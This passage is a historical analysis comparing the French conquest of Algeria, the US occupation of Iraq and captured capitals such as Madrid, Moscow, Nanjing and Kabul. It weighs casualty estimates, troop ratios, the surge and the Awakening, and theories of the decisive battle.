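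Historians disagree about how to describe this system. *French Colonial Counter-Insurgency* calls it an early form of modern counterinsurgency that combined force with conciliation. Rid (2009), in *Razzia*, argues that the same men developed the raids and the Arab bureaus, and that the two belong together. Gallois, in *The Destruction of the Islamic State of Being*, draws on Algerian writers, including Ahmed Bey, and counts the seizure of land and livelihoods as slow violence alongside the massacres. These accounts disagree less than they seem to about how the system worked, since the bureau's terms were attractive mainly because the alternative was another raid.

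Collective punishment produced submissions in Algeria, although it often backfires, as Kalyvas argues. Tribes probably submitted because they could usually expect the raids to stop once they did, and because Abd el-Kader could not protect their herds. Submission did not always give the French lasting control. The Dahra killings took place during a rising in an area the French had already counted as subdued. The army's inventory records the "submission of the greater part of Kabylia" on 24 May 1847, yet the French had to conquer Kabylia in a full campaign in 1857.

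### Soldiers and territory

| Date | French troops | Territory held |
|---|---|---|
| July 1830 | About 34,000 | Algiers |
| Autumn 1830 | Fewer, after the September cuts | Algiers and its surroundings |
| Late 1835 | 11,000 to 13,000 in the Mascara column alone | Algiers and points on the coast; Mascara only briefly |
| 1840s | About 100,000 | By the end of 1847, most of the north except Kabylia |
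| 1860s | About 100,000 | The whole north, including Kabylia |

The two figures of 100,000 are Heyberger's round numbers. Each works out to between 19 and 33 soldiers per 1,000 Algerians, depending on the estimate used for the 1830 population. Only the highest estimate, 5.2 million, puts the ratio below Quinlivan's 20. In the 1840s soldiers outnumbered European settlers.

France annexed Algeria in 1834, when it held little more than a few ports. Control came 17 and a half years after the fall of Algiers if it is dated to Abd el-Kader's surrender in 1847, or 27 years after if it is dated to the Kabyle campaign of 1857. The earlier date is better for the country the dey had actually governed, since he had not ruled the Kabyles either. The army went on to take the oases of the Sahara, finishing in 1902, but that was the conquest of a different territory.

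Taxation suggests that France gained control later than 1847. Officers in the Arab bureaus estimated each harvest, and Heyberger converts their figures into calories per person. The results for the years before 1859 are lower than the 985 calories a day for 1867, a famine year. Nobody could have lived on so little for years, so the officers must have been missing a large part of the crop. After 1859 the harvest figures follow rainfall somewhat better. French officials therefore seem to have missed much of the rural economy until almost thirty years after the fall of Algiers. But the figures for European farms have the same fault, so a new and understaffed bureaucracy may explain it just as well as Algerian evasion does.

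### How many Algerians died

The army counted its own dead. About 7,500 French soldiers died in action between 1830 and 1875, while Ruscio puts all French military deaths from 1830 to 1852 at nearly 100,000, most of them from fever and exhaustion. Deaths in action averaged fewer than 170 a year, below the Correlates of War threshold of 1,000. With deaths from disease included, as the project's rules require, the average was about 4,500 a year, well above the threshold.

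No such count exists for Algerians. Kateb's *La statistique coloniale en Algérie (1830-1962)* describes a statistical service whose main purpose was to inform the government about the French establishments. It tracked Europeans from 1833, and then counted Algerians only in the towns the army held. Officials did not register Algerian births and deaths until 1882, and historians generally treat the census of 1886 as the first reliable one.

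Estimates of the losses therefore depend on how many people lived in Algeria before the French came. Montenay (2013), in *Colonisation et population musulmane en Algérie*, shows how much the choice matters. Official counts found about 2.0 million Muslims in 1845, 2.6 million in the early 1860s and 2.1 million in 1872. The population fell by 1.4 million between 1830 and 1872 if it started at 3.5 million, but grew slightly if it started at just under 2 million. Montenay is sympathetic to the colonial administration, but his arithmetic is right. The low starting figure relies on the 1845 count, which is a poor basis because it probably missed people the French could not yet reach. Otherwise the Muslim population would have grown rapidly during a war of starvation, from 2.0 to 2.6 million in about sixteen years.

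| Estimate | Population in 1830 | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Xavier Yacono and Charles-Robert Ageron | 3 million | A limited decline to 1866; at most 500,000 in the famine of 1867–68 |
| Djilali Sari and Kamel Kateb | At least 4 million | About 800,000 from war, 1830–72; a further 800,000 to 1 million in the famine |
| Ruscio, drawing on Kateb | 4 million | 400,000 to 500,000, 1830–52 |
| Heyberger | At least 4.2 million, perhaps 5.2 million | Uses other historians' estimates |

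To avoid relying on the censuses, Heyberger used the army's enlistment registers. He sampled 11,992 records of the *tirailleurs*, Algerian infantry in French service, whose heights the army measured when they joined. Men born in the 1860s, 1870s and 1880s were taller than those born earlier. By Yacono's figures, the population grew so fast after 1872 that grain per head fell, so people should not have been getting taller. If Sari and Kateb are right that the population was larger in 1872 and then barely grew, food per head rose along with height.

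The test is ingenious, but it compares food and height across only seven groups of birth years, and the link falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It also supports a higher population in 1830 only indirectly, through a higher population in 1872. Heyberger reaches his 1830 figure of 4.2 million by adding other people's estimates of the deaths to the 1872 figure, so it cannot confirm those estimates.

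Montenay mentions another method, multiplying French army losses by 10 or 15. This gives roughly 75,000 to 110,000 Algerian dead if only the 7,500 French deaths in action are counted, and a million or more if all 100,000 military deaths are. Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Montenay also objects to blaming the conquest for famine and cholera, because they struck independent Morocco and Tunisia in the same years. Sari replies that the disaster of 1867–68 was much worse in Algeria. It seems safe to conclude that the war and its effects killed several hundred thousand people, and the great majority were civilians. Ruscio puts the combined military losses of Abd el-Kader and Ahmed at only about 10,000.

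The tens of thousands of Algerians who volunteered for the tirailleurs did not necessarily accept French rule. Using the enlistment registers, Heyberger finds that they came from the poorest rural families, that enlistment followed the farming calendar, and that one of the two main recruiting areas was the Chélif valley, where settlers had driven Algerians off the land.

### Resistance or indecision?

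For the first ten years the French had not decided what to do with Algeria. *Annales algériennes*, a history from 1836, describes how the government split civil from military authority in Algiers, sent out a civil administrator, then dropped the system and recalled him. In May 1838 Mathieu de Dombasle complained in *De l'avenir de l'Algérie* that politicians who thought the colony harmful kept quiet or said only half of what they believed. He reported that others wanted to finish subduing the country before deciding what to do with it. Even Tocqueville, who wanted to keep Algeria, wrote in 1837 that France had "neither the will nor the power" to subdue the Arabs at once.

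That leaves about seven years, from Bugeaud's appointment to Abd el-Kader's surrender, in which France was trying hard to conquer the interior and Algerian resistance was clearly what delayed it. By this reckoning, French indecision accounts for more than half of the delay. But indecision and resistance are hard to separate. The defeat at Constantine in 1836 was one reason the government accepted less in the Treaty of Tafna, and the peace then gave Abd el-Kader two years to prepare for the next war. If France had decided on conquest in 1830, it would have met a weaker enemy, though it would have known just as little about the country. The faster progress after 1840 does not prove that troop numbers were decisive, because Bugeaud changed the method of fighting as his army grew.

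Indecision in Paris explains much less of the slow pace of conquest after 1847. France still kept about 100,000 soldiers in Algeria in the 1860s, although it had no organised rival left in the north. It withdrew many of them to fight Prussia in 1870. The next spring Mohamed el-Mokrani, whose family had governed for the French since the fall of Constantine, led the largest revolt since Abd el-Kader's time. The French suppressed it, and no other rising on a national scale took place until 1954.

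## Iraq after the fall of Baghdad

Historians can follow the occupation of Iraq month by month and district by district, because the American-led coalition logged nearly 200,000 violent incidents by date and place, and a non-profit group has tallied civilian deaths since the invasion. In Algeria, the French army counted its own dead, but nobody kept a reliable count of Algerian deaths.

American troops took Baghdad on 9 April 2003, twenty days after the invasion began. On 1 May President George W. Bush declared major combat over. Soldiers found the deposed ruler, Saddam Hussein, in hiding on 13 December. By 2006 Iraq's Sunni and Shia Arabs were fighting a civil war. Violence fell steeply in the second half of 2007, and the last American troops withdrew in December 2011. In June 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State drove the Iraqi army out of Mosul, one of the country's largest cities.

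The United States never claimed Iraq as its own territory and wanted an Iraqi government that could run the country without American troops. It had not achieved that when its troops left after eight years and eight months, since the government lost Mosul two and a half years later.

### Counting the dead

About 140 American service members died before Bush's speech of 1 May 2003, and more than 4,000 died after it. The worst month of 2007 was May, with 126 deaths, according to *Testing the Surge* (Biddle, Friedman and Shapiro, 2012). From June 2008 to June 2011, deaths averaged fewer than 11 a month. The count of American deaths is close to complete because the armed forces announce each one, but it leaves out private contractors and the Iraqi soldiers and police who fought on the same side. It can also fall because troops stay on their bases, so a low figure does not prove that a district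 is under control.

The figures for civilian deaths below are the higher totals from Iraq Body Count's *Documented civilian deaths from violence*, which also gives lower ones.

| Year | Civilian deaths | Year | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 12,153 | 2011 | 4,162 |
| 2004 | 11,737 | 2012 | 4,622 |
| 2005 | 16,583 | 2013 | 9,852 |
| 2006 | 29,526 | 2014 | 20,218 |
| 2007 | 26,112 | 2015 | 17,578 |
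| 2008 | 10,286 | 2016 | 16,393 |
| 2009 | 5,382 | 2017 | 13,183 |
| 2010 | 4,167 | 2018 | 3,319 |

March and April 2003 account for 7,435 of these deaths. About 112,700, some fifteen times as many, occurred from May 2003 to the end of 2011.

Iraq Body Count compiles press reports and checks them against hospital, morgue and other records. It misses unreported deaths, and warns that even its higher totals may leave out many. Late reports also change the figures. The group first recorded 17,049 civilian deaths for 2014, but *Iraq 2015* (2016) gave 20,030 a year later. The group generally excludes combatants, and its separate running total that includes them is about 300,000.

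A household survey by the Iraqi government and the World Health Organization estimated 151,000 violent deaths between March 2003 and June 2006. Iraq Body Count, a press-based count of civilian deaths, recorded about 52,000 for the same months. The survey did not separate combatants from civilians, which explains part of the gap, but probably not all of it. The press-based count is therefore more reliable for comparing months than for estimating the total number of deaths. Comparing months still assumes that reporters covered the war about equally well throughout, which is doubtful for the most dangerous months.

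### Too few soldiers

American planners deliberately kept the invasion force small. They believed that technology gave them a huge advantage and that many Iraqis would welcome them, according to the Army's own history, *The U.S. Army in the Iraq War* (Rayburn, Sobchak and colleagues, 2019). The force beat the Iraqi army but could not take over when the Iraqi state collapsed. Looters stripped the country's infrastructure, and large areas had hardly any troops. American leaders then decided to reduce the force further.

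General Raymond Odierno, who had held senior commands in Iraq, commissioned this history in 2013. It draws on nearly 30,000 pages of declassified documents and on interviews with Bush and every commander of the war, according to Army War College Press. It was finished in 2016, but the Army did not publish it until 2019. Army Times reports in *Army's long-awaited Iraq war study finds Iran was the only winner* (2019) that some people blamed the delay on worries about airing "dirty laundry". The history is frank about American mistakes, but it mostly takes the point of view of the commanders in Baghdad, so it is a better guide to what they believed than to why Iraqis fought.

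The US Army's manual had adopted a standard associated with Quinlivan, 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants. For about 30 million Iraqis, that meant 600,000 personnel. In December 2006 there were 155,000 foreign troops and 323,000 Iraqi soldiers and police, or about 16 per 1,000, and many of the Iraqi personnel were poorly trained or took sides in the civil war.

The troop shortage explains the disorder of 2003 well but the later changes in violence poorly. American troop strength averaged 135,000 to 140,000 between August 2003 and February 2007, while civilian deaths rose from about 520 a month in the autumn of 2003 to about 2,900 in the winter of 2006–07. Violence then fell in 2007, although the combined force never reached the Army's standard.

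### The orders of May 2003

L. Paul Bremer arrived in Baghdad on 12 May 2003 to head the Coalition Provisional Authority, the occupation government. He held full executive, legislative and judicial power, according to a history by RAND, an American research institute. *ON POINT II*, a US Army history, dates his Order 1 to 16 May. The order began *de-Baathification*, the removal of senior members of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs. A week later, Order 2 dissolved the Iraqi army and several other state bodies.

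Machiavelli thought that states run by appointed officials, as Iraq was, were easy to hold once the ruler was gone. Bremer dismissed many of Iraq's officials, much as the French had deported the Turks who governed Algeria.

Rayburn and colleagues conclude that the two orders made the situation far worse. Byman, in *An Autopsy of the Iraq Debacle*, agrees that the orders were mistakes, as were the shortage of troops, the poor planning and the failure to prepare a government in advance. But he argues that these mistakes aggravated problems any occupier would have faced, including a divided society.

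The state had also collapsed before Bremer arrived. He later argued that there was no army left to disband because the soldiers had already gone home. That reasonably supports the claim that he did not break up a working army, but it does not explain why he chose not to recall the soldiers.

Civilian deaths rose from 545 in May 2003 to 833 in August, then fell to 487 in November. The rise might reflect the anger of the officers Bremer dismissed, or the time insurgents would have needed to organise regardless of what he did. His orders applied to the whole country at once, so there is no similar region without them for comparison. The Kurdish north largely governed itself, but it differed from the rest of Iraq in too many other ways to serve as one.

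De-Baathification also continued after the occupation government ended, under Iraqi commissions that Terrill covers in his study of the policy for the Army War College. American decisions began the purge but cannot fully explain why it lasted.

### A war among Iraqis

Sunni insurgents, Shia militias, Kurdish parties, jihadists and the Iranian government all moved into the power vacuum left by the collapse of the Iraqi state. The jihadist group al-Qaeda in Iraq attacked Shia civilians to start a sectarian war. Many Sunnis boycotted the first election, in January 2005, which gave Shia Islamist parties control of the government and the drafting of the constitution. Some government forces then took part in sectarian killings.

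American commanders still thought that the insurgents mainly wanted foreign troops to leave. They closed bases and sped up the handover to Iraqi forces, which Rayburn and colleagues believe hastened the civil war. In February 2006 bombers destroyed the dome of a Shia shrine in Samarra. Many accounts date the civil war from that attack, but the Army's historians think that it began when Saddam fell and that coalition leaders recognised it only in 2006.

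The coalition's incident reports support the view that there was more than one war in Iraq. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, distinguish a sectarian conflict in mixed areas from a more nationalist insurgency in Sunni ones. They estimate that a district with no Sunni voters would have 0.14 attacks on coalition or Iraqi forces per 1,000 residents over six months, compared with about 2.3 in an entirely Sunni district. Iraq had just over 100 districts, and 25 of them accounted for 90 per cent of incidents in 2006.

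Most of Iraq was therefore fairly quiet. But people in a quiet district might have obeyed Baghdad, a Kurdish party or a local militia, and the incident reports do not show which.

Biddle and colleagues reject the theory that the killing ended because Sunnis and Shias had finished driving each other out of mixed neighbourhoods. Much of the violence in 2005 and 2006 was in Anbar, a western province with almost no Shias to drive out. In Baghdad the main Shia militia, the Jaish al-Mahdi, cleared mixed districts and then used them as bases for attacks on Sunni ones. By mid-2007 it had emptied perhaps half of a Sunni area that had held more than 1.5 million people, so it had plenty of territory left to take when the violence dropped.

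The evidence on outside support is thinner. Iran armed Shia militias, and foreign fighters entered through Syria. Army Times reports that the Army history says Iran "appears to be the only victor", but that doesn't show that Iran did much to prolong the war. The incident reports record where bombs exploded but not who paid for them. Foreign weapons and recruits probably made the insurgents more dangerous, but they don't explain why so many insurgents changed sides in 2006 and 2007.

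### The surge and the Awakening

In January 2007 Bush announced the *surge*, a reinforcement of about 30,000 soldiers. The new commander, General David Petraeus, moved troops out of large bases and into small posts among the population. Some Sunni tribes in Anbar had already turned against al-Qaeda in Iraq the previous autumn, in a movement called the *Awakening*. As it spread, the Americans paid its fighters, the Sons of Iraq, $300 a month each. By the end of 2007 they numbered about 100,000, many of them former insurgents.

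It was a purchased peace, like the one Spain made with the Chichimecas in 1590, but here the recipients also supplied intelligence and fought.

Biddle and colleagues argue that neither the surge nor the Awakening would have reduced violence without the other, although supporters of each claimed the credit. They tested these claims with 193,264 incident reports from February 2004 to December 2008 and interviews with 70 coalition officers.

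Sunni groups had tried to change sides at least four times before the surge. In 2004 the Albu Nimr tribe offered to fight al-Qaeda in Iraq, and the Americans assigned a dozen special forces soldiers to help. Al-Qaeda killed many of the tribesmen, and the alliance collapsed. In late 2005 seventeen elders formed the Anbar People's Council. Within about two months al-Qaeda had killed nearly half of the founders and bombed a recruiting drive, killing seventy people, and the council disbanded. The council had more popular support than the tribe that later began the Awakening. At least 150,000 American troops were in Iraq at the time, more than usual, but they were not protecting the council's leaders.

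To test whether the surge could have succeeded alone, the researchers studied 38 areas where officers could say when the Sons of Iraq had formed. They measured monthly incidents as a percentage of each area's worst month, then compared the trends in the three months before and after the Sons of Iraq formed there. Violence fell by an average of 2.5 percentage points a month before and 5.8 points a month after. The trend improved in 24 areas. Of the other 14, the researchers count only three as clear evidence that the surge was enough by itself and consider eleven ambiguous.

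By one calculation, if violence had kept falling at its earlier rate, it would still have been at its mid-2006 level in mid-2008, when the last surge brigade was leaving. The surge had also not beaten the insurgents before they changed sides, since violence in their areas still averaged 97 per cent of its pre-surge level when the Sons of Iraq formed.

This is good evidence that the Awakening mattered, but the Sons of Iraq did not form at random and may have appeared where American units were already becoming more effective, or where violence was close to its natural peak. The researchers found that violence fell faster after the groups formed whichever interval they used, from one month to twelve, which makes a coincidence of timing less likely. They did not interview the insurgents, so they cannot rule out that many changed sides because they expected the surge to defeat them.

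Minkov and Tikuisis challenge this chronology in *Revisiting the 2007 Surge in Iraq*. Using the same type of incident data, they find that violence had generally peaked before the surge. Berman and colleagues also date the decline in Sunni areas to October 2006. Civilian deaths fit both accounts. They peaked at 3,298 in July 2006, the highest monthly figure between May 2003 and the American withdrawal, but most of the fall came after the reinforcements arrived. There were still 2,483 deaths in August 2007, followed by 1,391 in September and 997 in December.

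The Sons of Iraq had made their contracts with American soldiers, and many of their leaders wanted the Americans to keep the Iraqi government's forces away from them. When the Americans left, nobody remained whom both sides trusted to enforce the bargain, a weakness that the theory of war as bargaining would predict. This may have helped Islamic State to return in strength, but Biddle and colleagues' data end in 2008 and cannot be used to test this.

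### Buying information

American commanders could also spend money on local projects such as water supply and rubbish collection. Berman and colleagues tested whether the projects reduced attacks. Their theory, which adds a motive to Kalyvas's account of informers, is that residents will tell the army where the insurgents are if they gain enough from its control of the area, and that useful services give them more to gain.

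The team examined 29,975 projects costing about $3.1 billion, in 104 districts over ten half-year periods. Districts that received more money had more attacks, because commanders spent it where the fighting was worst. The researchers therefore tested whether attacks within a district fell when spending there rose, allowing for existing trends.

Spending had no detectable effect on violence from 2004 to 2006. In 2007 and 2008, each extra dollar per resident was associated with 1.59 fewer attacks per 100,000 residents over half a year. The average over the whole war was 58.6 attacks, so the researchers estimated that offsetting that much violence would cost about $37 per person. This assumes that the thirty-seventh dollar would reduce violence as much as the first, which is unlikely.

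Projects costing $50,000 or less reduced violence six or seven times as much per dollar as larger ones. Officers near the site could approve small projects with less paperwork, so the money was more likely to go on something residents wanted. The much larger sums spent through other reconstruction programmes did not reduce violence.

The apparent effect of the money may partly be due to the efforts of the soldiers who spent it, because the researchers had no direct measure of troop numbers in each district. They repeated the analysis without Baghdad, where most of the reinforcements went, and got much the same result. Extra troops are therefore an unlikely explanation, but the new methods of patrolling could still account for part of the effect.

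### Did capturing Saddam reduce the violence?

The incident reports used in both studies begin in February 2004, two months after American soldiers captured Saddam, so only the data on civilian deaths cover the months before and after his capture.

| Month | Civilian deaths |
|---|---|
| October 2003 | 515 |
| November 2003 | 487 |
| December 2003 (capture on the 13th) | 524 |
| January 2004 | 610 |
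| February 2004 | 663 |
| March 2004 | 1,004 |
| April 2004 | 1,303 |

Deaths in the first three full months after Saddam's capture were 45 per cent higher than in the three full months before it. In April both Sunni and Shia groups rose against the coalition. There is no sign here that the capture reduced the violence, and any benefit must have been small or short-lived. The rise does not show that the capture made things worse, since the insurgency was already growing and deaths might have risen faster with Saddam free.

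The result makes sense if the insurgents were not fighting on Saddam's orders. The Shia militias had been his enemies, and al-Qaeda in Iraq had its own leader, so Saddam could not surrender on behalf of any of them after his capture.

District records can show that violence fell faster after the Sons of Iraq formed, because the groups formed in different places in different months. Researchers cannot make the same comparison for events that affected all of Iraq at once, such as the capture of Saddam or the order dissolving the army. Petraeus also enforced the same methods everywhere, so Biddle and colleagues could not separate the effect of his methods from that of the extra troops.

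Evidence from Iraq also cannot show whether the same measures would work elsewhere. Child's *Hearts and minds cannot be bought* found that the same American spending programme had no discernible effect on violence in Afghanistan from 2005 to 2009. Biddle and colleagues similarly doubted that sending reinforcements would work in Afghanistan, where no large body of insurgents had changed sides.

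## Captured capitals and won battles that did not end wars

Before Baghdad, the fall of other capitals had also looked like the end of a war. French armies took Madrid in 1808 and Moscow in 1812, a British force burned Washington in 1814, and the Japanese took Nanjing in 1937. None of the defenders gave in. But Mexico signed a peace treaty less than five months after losing its capital in 1847, and France agreed to terms a month after Paris surrendered in 1871.

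### Madrid, Moscow, Washington and Nanjing

In 1808 Napoleon gained Madrid and the Spanish crown without gaining control of the country. His troops entered the capital as allies in March. In April he summoned the king, Ferdinand VII, and Ferdinand's father to Bayonne, in France. In early May he pressed both into giving up the crown, which he passed to his own brother Joseph. Spanish provincial committees, called *juntas*, refused to recognise the transfer. In July one of their armies captured a French corps at Bailén, and Joseph left Madrid less than two weeks after arriving.

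Napoleon retook Madrid in December 1808. Spain's central junta moved to Seville and later to Cádiz, a port that the French besieged but could not starve because the British navy supplied it. If the French spread out to control the countryside, a British army based in Portugal could defeat their scattered units. If they gathered to fight that army, guerrillas took over the districts they had left. The French abandoned Madrid for good in May 1813.

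Napoleon entered Moscow on 14 September 1812, a week after the battle of Borodino, but the tsar's government was in St Petersburg, and about 120,000 Russian soldiers were still in the field nearby. Fire destroyed most of the city. Napoleon waited five weeks for Tsar Alexander to negotiate, got no answer, and began his retreat on 19 October.

Prussia's king lost Berlin in October 1806 but fought on for more than eight months because he still had a Russian army on his side. Defense and the National Interest's *Thinking about cities and war* attributes the resistance in Russia and Spain to primitive societies and xenophobic nationalism. This explanation is weak because Prussia also kept fighting, and it was neither primitive nor unusually xenophobic.

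About 4,000 British soldiers scattered a larger American force on 24 August 1814, burned the Capitol and the president's house in Washington, and left the next night. They had never meant to keep the city. Washington was a small town in a country where the states raised their own militias and taxes, and President Madison was back within three days. The two sides made peace four months later, but negotiations had begun before the raid, and the treaty restored the pre-war borders.

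By the time Nanjing fell, on 13 December 1937, China's government had announced its move to Chongqing, far up the Yangtze. Japanese troops massacred prisoners and civilians in the captured city. The Chinese army had suffered heavy losses, but it still had well over a million men, and it received supplies from the Soviet Union and later along a road from Burma. In January 1938 the Japanese prime minister, Konoe Fumimaro, announced that Japan would no longer negotiate with China's government. This ruled out a deal with the only people who could have ordered the Chinese army to stop fighting. Japan later set up a collaborationist government in Nanjing, and it still held the city when it surrendered in 1945.

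### Kabul, captured three times

Kabul fell three times between 1996 and 2021. The Taliban, an Islamist movement, emerged in 1994 in Kandahar province, about 500 kilometres from the capital. *Capitals Under Siege* (Uzonyi, 2025) describes how they fought their way through the south and twice failed to take Kabul before capturing it in September 1996. The government's leaders had fled to the mountains in the north.

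*Capital cities in civil wars* proposes that other states treat whoever controls the capital as the sovereign authority. If so, Kabul was an exception, because only three states recognised the Taliban government, and the government it had ousted kept Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations. The ousted leaders also kept some territory and an army, which formed the core of the Northern Alliance. The Alliance returned to Kabul with American air support on 13 November 2001.

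The Taliban lost Kandahar, their last city, in early December 2001. Some of their leaders had offered to give it up if the movement's head, Mullah Omar, could live there in peace, but the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, rejected any such arrangement. The Taliban were absent from the conference in Bonn where other Afghan factions agreed on a new government. Many Taliban leaders crossed into Pakistan and rebuilt the movement there. No one can know whether they would have kept a bargain made in 2001. The United States signed an agreement with them in February 2020, on much worse terms and without the Afghan government it was supposed to protect.

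As American troops left in 2021, the Taliban overran rural districts across the country, and from 6 August they took one provincial capital after another, often by arranging the garrison's surrender. They entered Kabul on 15 August with hardly any fighting. They had lost the city nineteen years and nine months earlier, near the start of the war for control of Afghanistan, and retook it near the end. Their final advance was quick because they had already spent well over a decade building up control of the countryside.

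### Mexico City and Paris

American troops under Winfield Scott captured Mexico City on 14 September 1847. President Santa Anna resigned two days later, and a new government formed at Querétaro, about 200 kilometres away. Its regular army was in ruins, no foreign power was coming to help, and it feared rural revolts as well as the Americans. On 2 February 1848 it signed the Treaty of Guadalupe Hidalgo. Mexico lost about half its territory, including Texas, and received 15 million dollars. The settlement depended partly on the American negotiator, Nicholas Trist, who had ignored an order to come home.

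The Franco-Prussian War continued after France lost its ruler and ended only after it lost its capital. On 2 September 1870, Emperor Napoleon III surrendered at Sedan with an entire army. Republicans in Paris overthrew his regime two days later and continued the war. The Germans besieged the city while the interior minister, Léon Gambetta, raised new armies in the provinces. Those armies had also lost by the time Paris surrendered on 28 January 1871.

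The armistice gave the French time to elect an assembly with the authority to make peace. The government it chose signed the main terms on 26 February, and the assembly approved them on 1 March. France gave up Alsace and part of Lorraine and promised to pay an indemnity. Many Parisians were furious, and in March they set up a rebel government, the Commune, which French troops crushed in May. Having a French government sign the peace greatly helped the Germans, because that government then had to enforce it.

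| Capital | Who could sign for the defenders | Forces still fighting | Outside help | What the attacker wanted | Time from fall to settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid, December 1808 | A junta that refused; the king was a prisoner | Regional armies and guerrillas | British army and navy | A new dynasty | None before the French left in 1813 |
| Moscow, 1812 | The tsar, who refused | About 120,000 men nearby | Little in the field | Concessions from the tsar | None |
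| Washington, 1814 | The president | Regulars and state militias | None | A raid | 4 months, on pre-war borders |
| Nanjing, 1937 | A government Japan refused to deal with | More than a million men | Soviet, later also British and American | A dependent China | None |
| Kabul, 2001 | Taliban leaders, excluded from the talks | Scattered fighters | Refuge in Pakistan | A new government | More than 18 years |
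| Mexico City, 1847 | A new government at Querétaro | Few regulars; some guerrillas | None | Territory in the north | 4½ months |
| Paris, 1871 | A government backed by an elected assembly | Beaten provincial armies | None | Two border regions and money | 1 month |

The last two attackers had every advantage at once, so the cases cannot show which advantage mattered most. The Moscow case suggests that modest aims do not end a war while the defender has a strong army, and the Kabul case suggests that destroying the army does not end one if its leaders have a refuge and nothing to gain by surrendering. Mexico City is the closest to a controlled comparison, because a French army also took it in 1863. This time the invader wanted to install Maximilian as emperor, and Benito Juárez's government moved north and outlasted him. Juárez also had American support by the end, so the attacker's aims were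 not the only difference.

The Americans in 1848 and the Germans in 1871 each took border territory and withdrew, without trying to rule the whole country whose capital they held. Their quick settlements show that a government can be made to give up part of its country quickly if it expects to keep the rest, but they are poor evidence that a whole country can be conquered quickly.

### What the datasets cover

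No dataset appears to record when invaders took each capital and compare this with how much longer the war lasted. Existing datasets cover parts of the question. *Interstate War Battle dataset (1823–2003)* (Min 2021) compiles the outcomes of battles in wars between states. peacesciencer's *cow_capitals*, a file for conflict researchers, lists each state's capital and when it moved. But its compiler chose to leave out the Spanish Republic's move to Valencia in 1936, the kind of wartime relocation that such a study would need.

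Counting the days from a capital's fall to a peace settlement would also be misleading without considering the terms of peace. The settlement came 122 days after Washington fell and 141 days after Mexico City fell, so Washington's capture would look more decisive.

Uzonyi coded every rebel attack on a capital in civil wars from 1989 to 2019, except those on purely civilian targets. He distinguishes a *siege*, in which rebels from elsewhere dig in around the city, from a *blitz*, in which they rush it from a distance. In February 2008 rebels in Chad raced almost 800 kilometres to N'Djamena and reached the presidential palace, but they were retreating within two days of entering the city. Uzonyi found no statistically significant link between blitzes and victory.

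Rebels won in 7 of the 44 years in which a group was besieging a capital (16 per cent), compared with 16 of the other 1,803 years (0.9 per cent). Each rebel group's war with a government counts separately in each year. The link between sieges and rebel victory remained after Uzonyi allowed for the rebels' strength and for the kind of group that chooses a siege. Sieges were not linked to negotiated settlements, which counts against the idea that pressure on the capital persuades governments to settle.

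These figures do not measure what happens after a capital falls. Part of the result also follows from the definitions, because the Uppsala programme, whose data Uzonyi uses, defines a government as the party that controls the capital. It would therefore be hard for rebels to win without taking it. The difference between sieges and blitzes is more informative. Groups that besiege a capital have usually had to fight their way across the country, as the Taliban did before 1996, so they have already done some of the slow work of conquest.

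Uzonyi also describes a case in which capturing a leader did not help his captors. In 1990 the Jamaat al-Muslimeen, an Islamist group in Trinidad, seized parliament and took the prime minister hostage, expecting him to give in. He refused, the army surrounded the building, and the rebels surrendered after five days.

Statistical studies have examined battles more than capitals. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, analysed 379 observations of battles in twentieth-century wars, mostly involving Western powers or Israel. If a single spectacular victory tends to settle a war, wars should end more often after battles whose losses depart sharply from the previous trend. The estimated chance that a war would end at a given battle rose from about 8 per cent to 25 per cent at the most extreme departures from the trend. This effect was not statistically significant in his main model, but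 it was in a version that included each side's rate of loss.

Ramsay found a clearer pattern in the number of days of battle. The chance of peace rose over the first 30 or 40 days, fell for a long stretch, and rose again in the longest wars. He suggests that some states go to war after a bluff fails and soon back out, so the wars that continue are those in which both sides are determined to win. An early defeat may therefore end a war mainly when the loser never wanted to fight it.

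### The idea of the decisive battle

Edward Creasy's *The Fifteen Decisive Battles of the World* (1851) made the idea of the decisive battle popular in English. Creasy chose battles, from Marathon in 490 BC to Waterloo in 1815, that he thought would have changed later history if they had gone the other way, whether or not they ended the war. After Blenheim (1704), the fighting went on for about nine more years, and Sweden and Russia did not make peace until twelve years after Poltava (1709). After Gaugamela, Alexander still had years of war ahead of him in Bactria and Sogdia. Many later writers used "decisive" both for battles that settled who would probably win and for battles that finished the war, which made the first kind sound like the second.

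The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz was careful about how much capturing a capital could achieve, though he became the main authority for the belief that one great blow could win a war. In *On War*, he called for the "annihilation" of the enemy through concentrated attacks, and his principles influenced German military thought for more than a century. *Center of Gravity* (Strange and Iron, 2004) quotes an often-skipped passage in which he compares several captured capitals. Holding Vienna did not bring Napoleon peace in 1805, but beating the Austrian and Russian armies at Austerlitz did. Clausewitz thought taking Moscow would probably have brought peace if Napoleon had also smashed the Russian army. He also thought taking Paris in 1814 would not have ended the war if Napoleon had still had a sizeable army.

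Strange and Iron conclude that Clausewitz used "centre of gravity" to mean the enemy's main strength, usually an army, considered in relation to the opposing force. They blame a loose English translation for NATO's definition, under which almost anything can qualify. Echevarria, in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity*, complains that each American service redefined the term to suit itself. The Marine Corps, for example, at first equated it with the enemy's weak points.

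Around the end of the nineteenth century, the German historian Hans Delbrück divided strategy into two types. A strategy of *annihilation* aims to destroy the enemy's army in battle. A strategy of *attrition*, or exhaustion, combines battles with blockade, occupation of territory and destruction of supplies until the enemy prefers terms to further losses. Delbrück put Frederick the Great of Prussia in the second group, which angered officers who admired Frederick as a master of the decisive battle. The American historian Russell Weigley argued in *The Age of Battles* (1991) that generals from 1631 to 1815 kept looking for a battle that would end the war and rarely found one.

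Cathal Nolan extended this argument in *The Allure of Battle* (2017). He claims that, with few exceptions, wars between major powers ended through "grinding exhaustion" (quoted in Modern War Institute's *Cathal J. Nolan, The Allure of Battle*), and that leaders who expected a short, brilliant campaign often started wars they could not finish. Prussia's quick victories are the obvious exceptions. According to New York Journal of Books' *The Allure of Battle*, even Helmuth von Moltke, who commanded the Prussian army, thought such wars would probably never happen again.

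Those exceptions deserve more weight than Nolan gives them. Austria made peace 24 days after Austerlitz in 1805, and agreed to preliminary terms 23 days after Prussia beat it at Königgrätz in 1866. Exhaustion cannot explain why wars ended so soon after they began. In 1866, though, Prussia stopped short of Vienna and took no land from Austria itself, so the battle settled a dispute about who would lead Germany. Austria might not have accepted defeat so readily if its own survival had been at stake.

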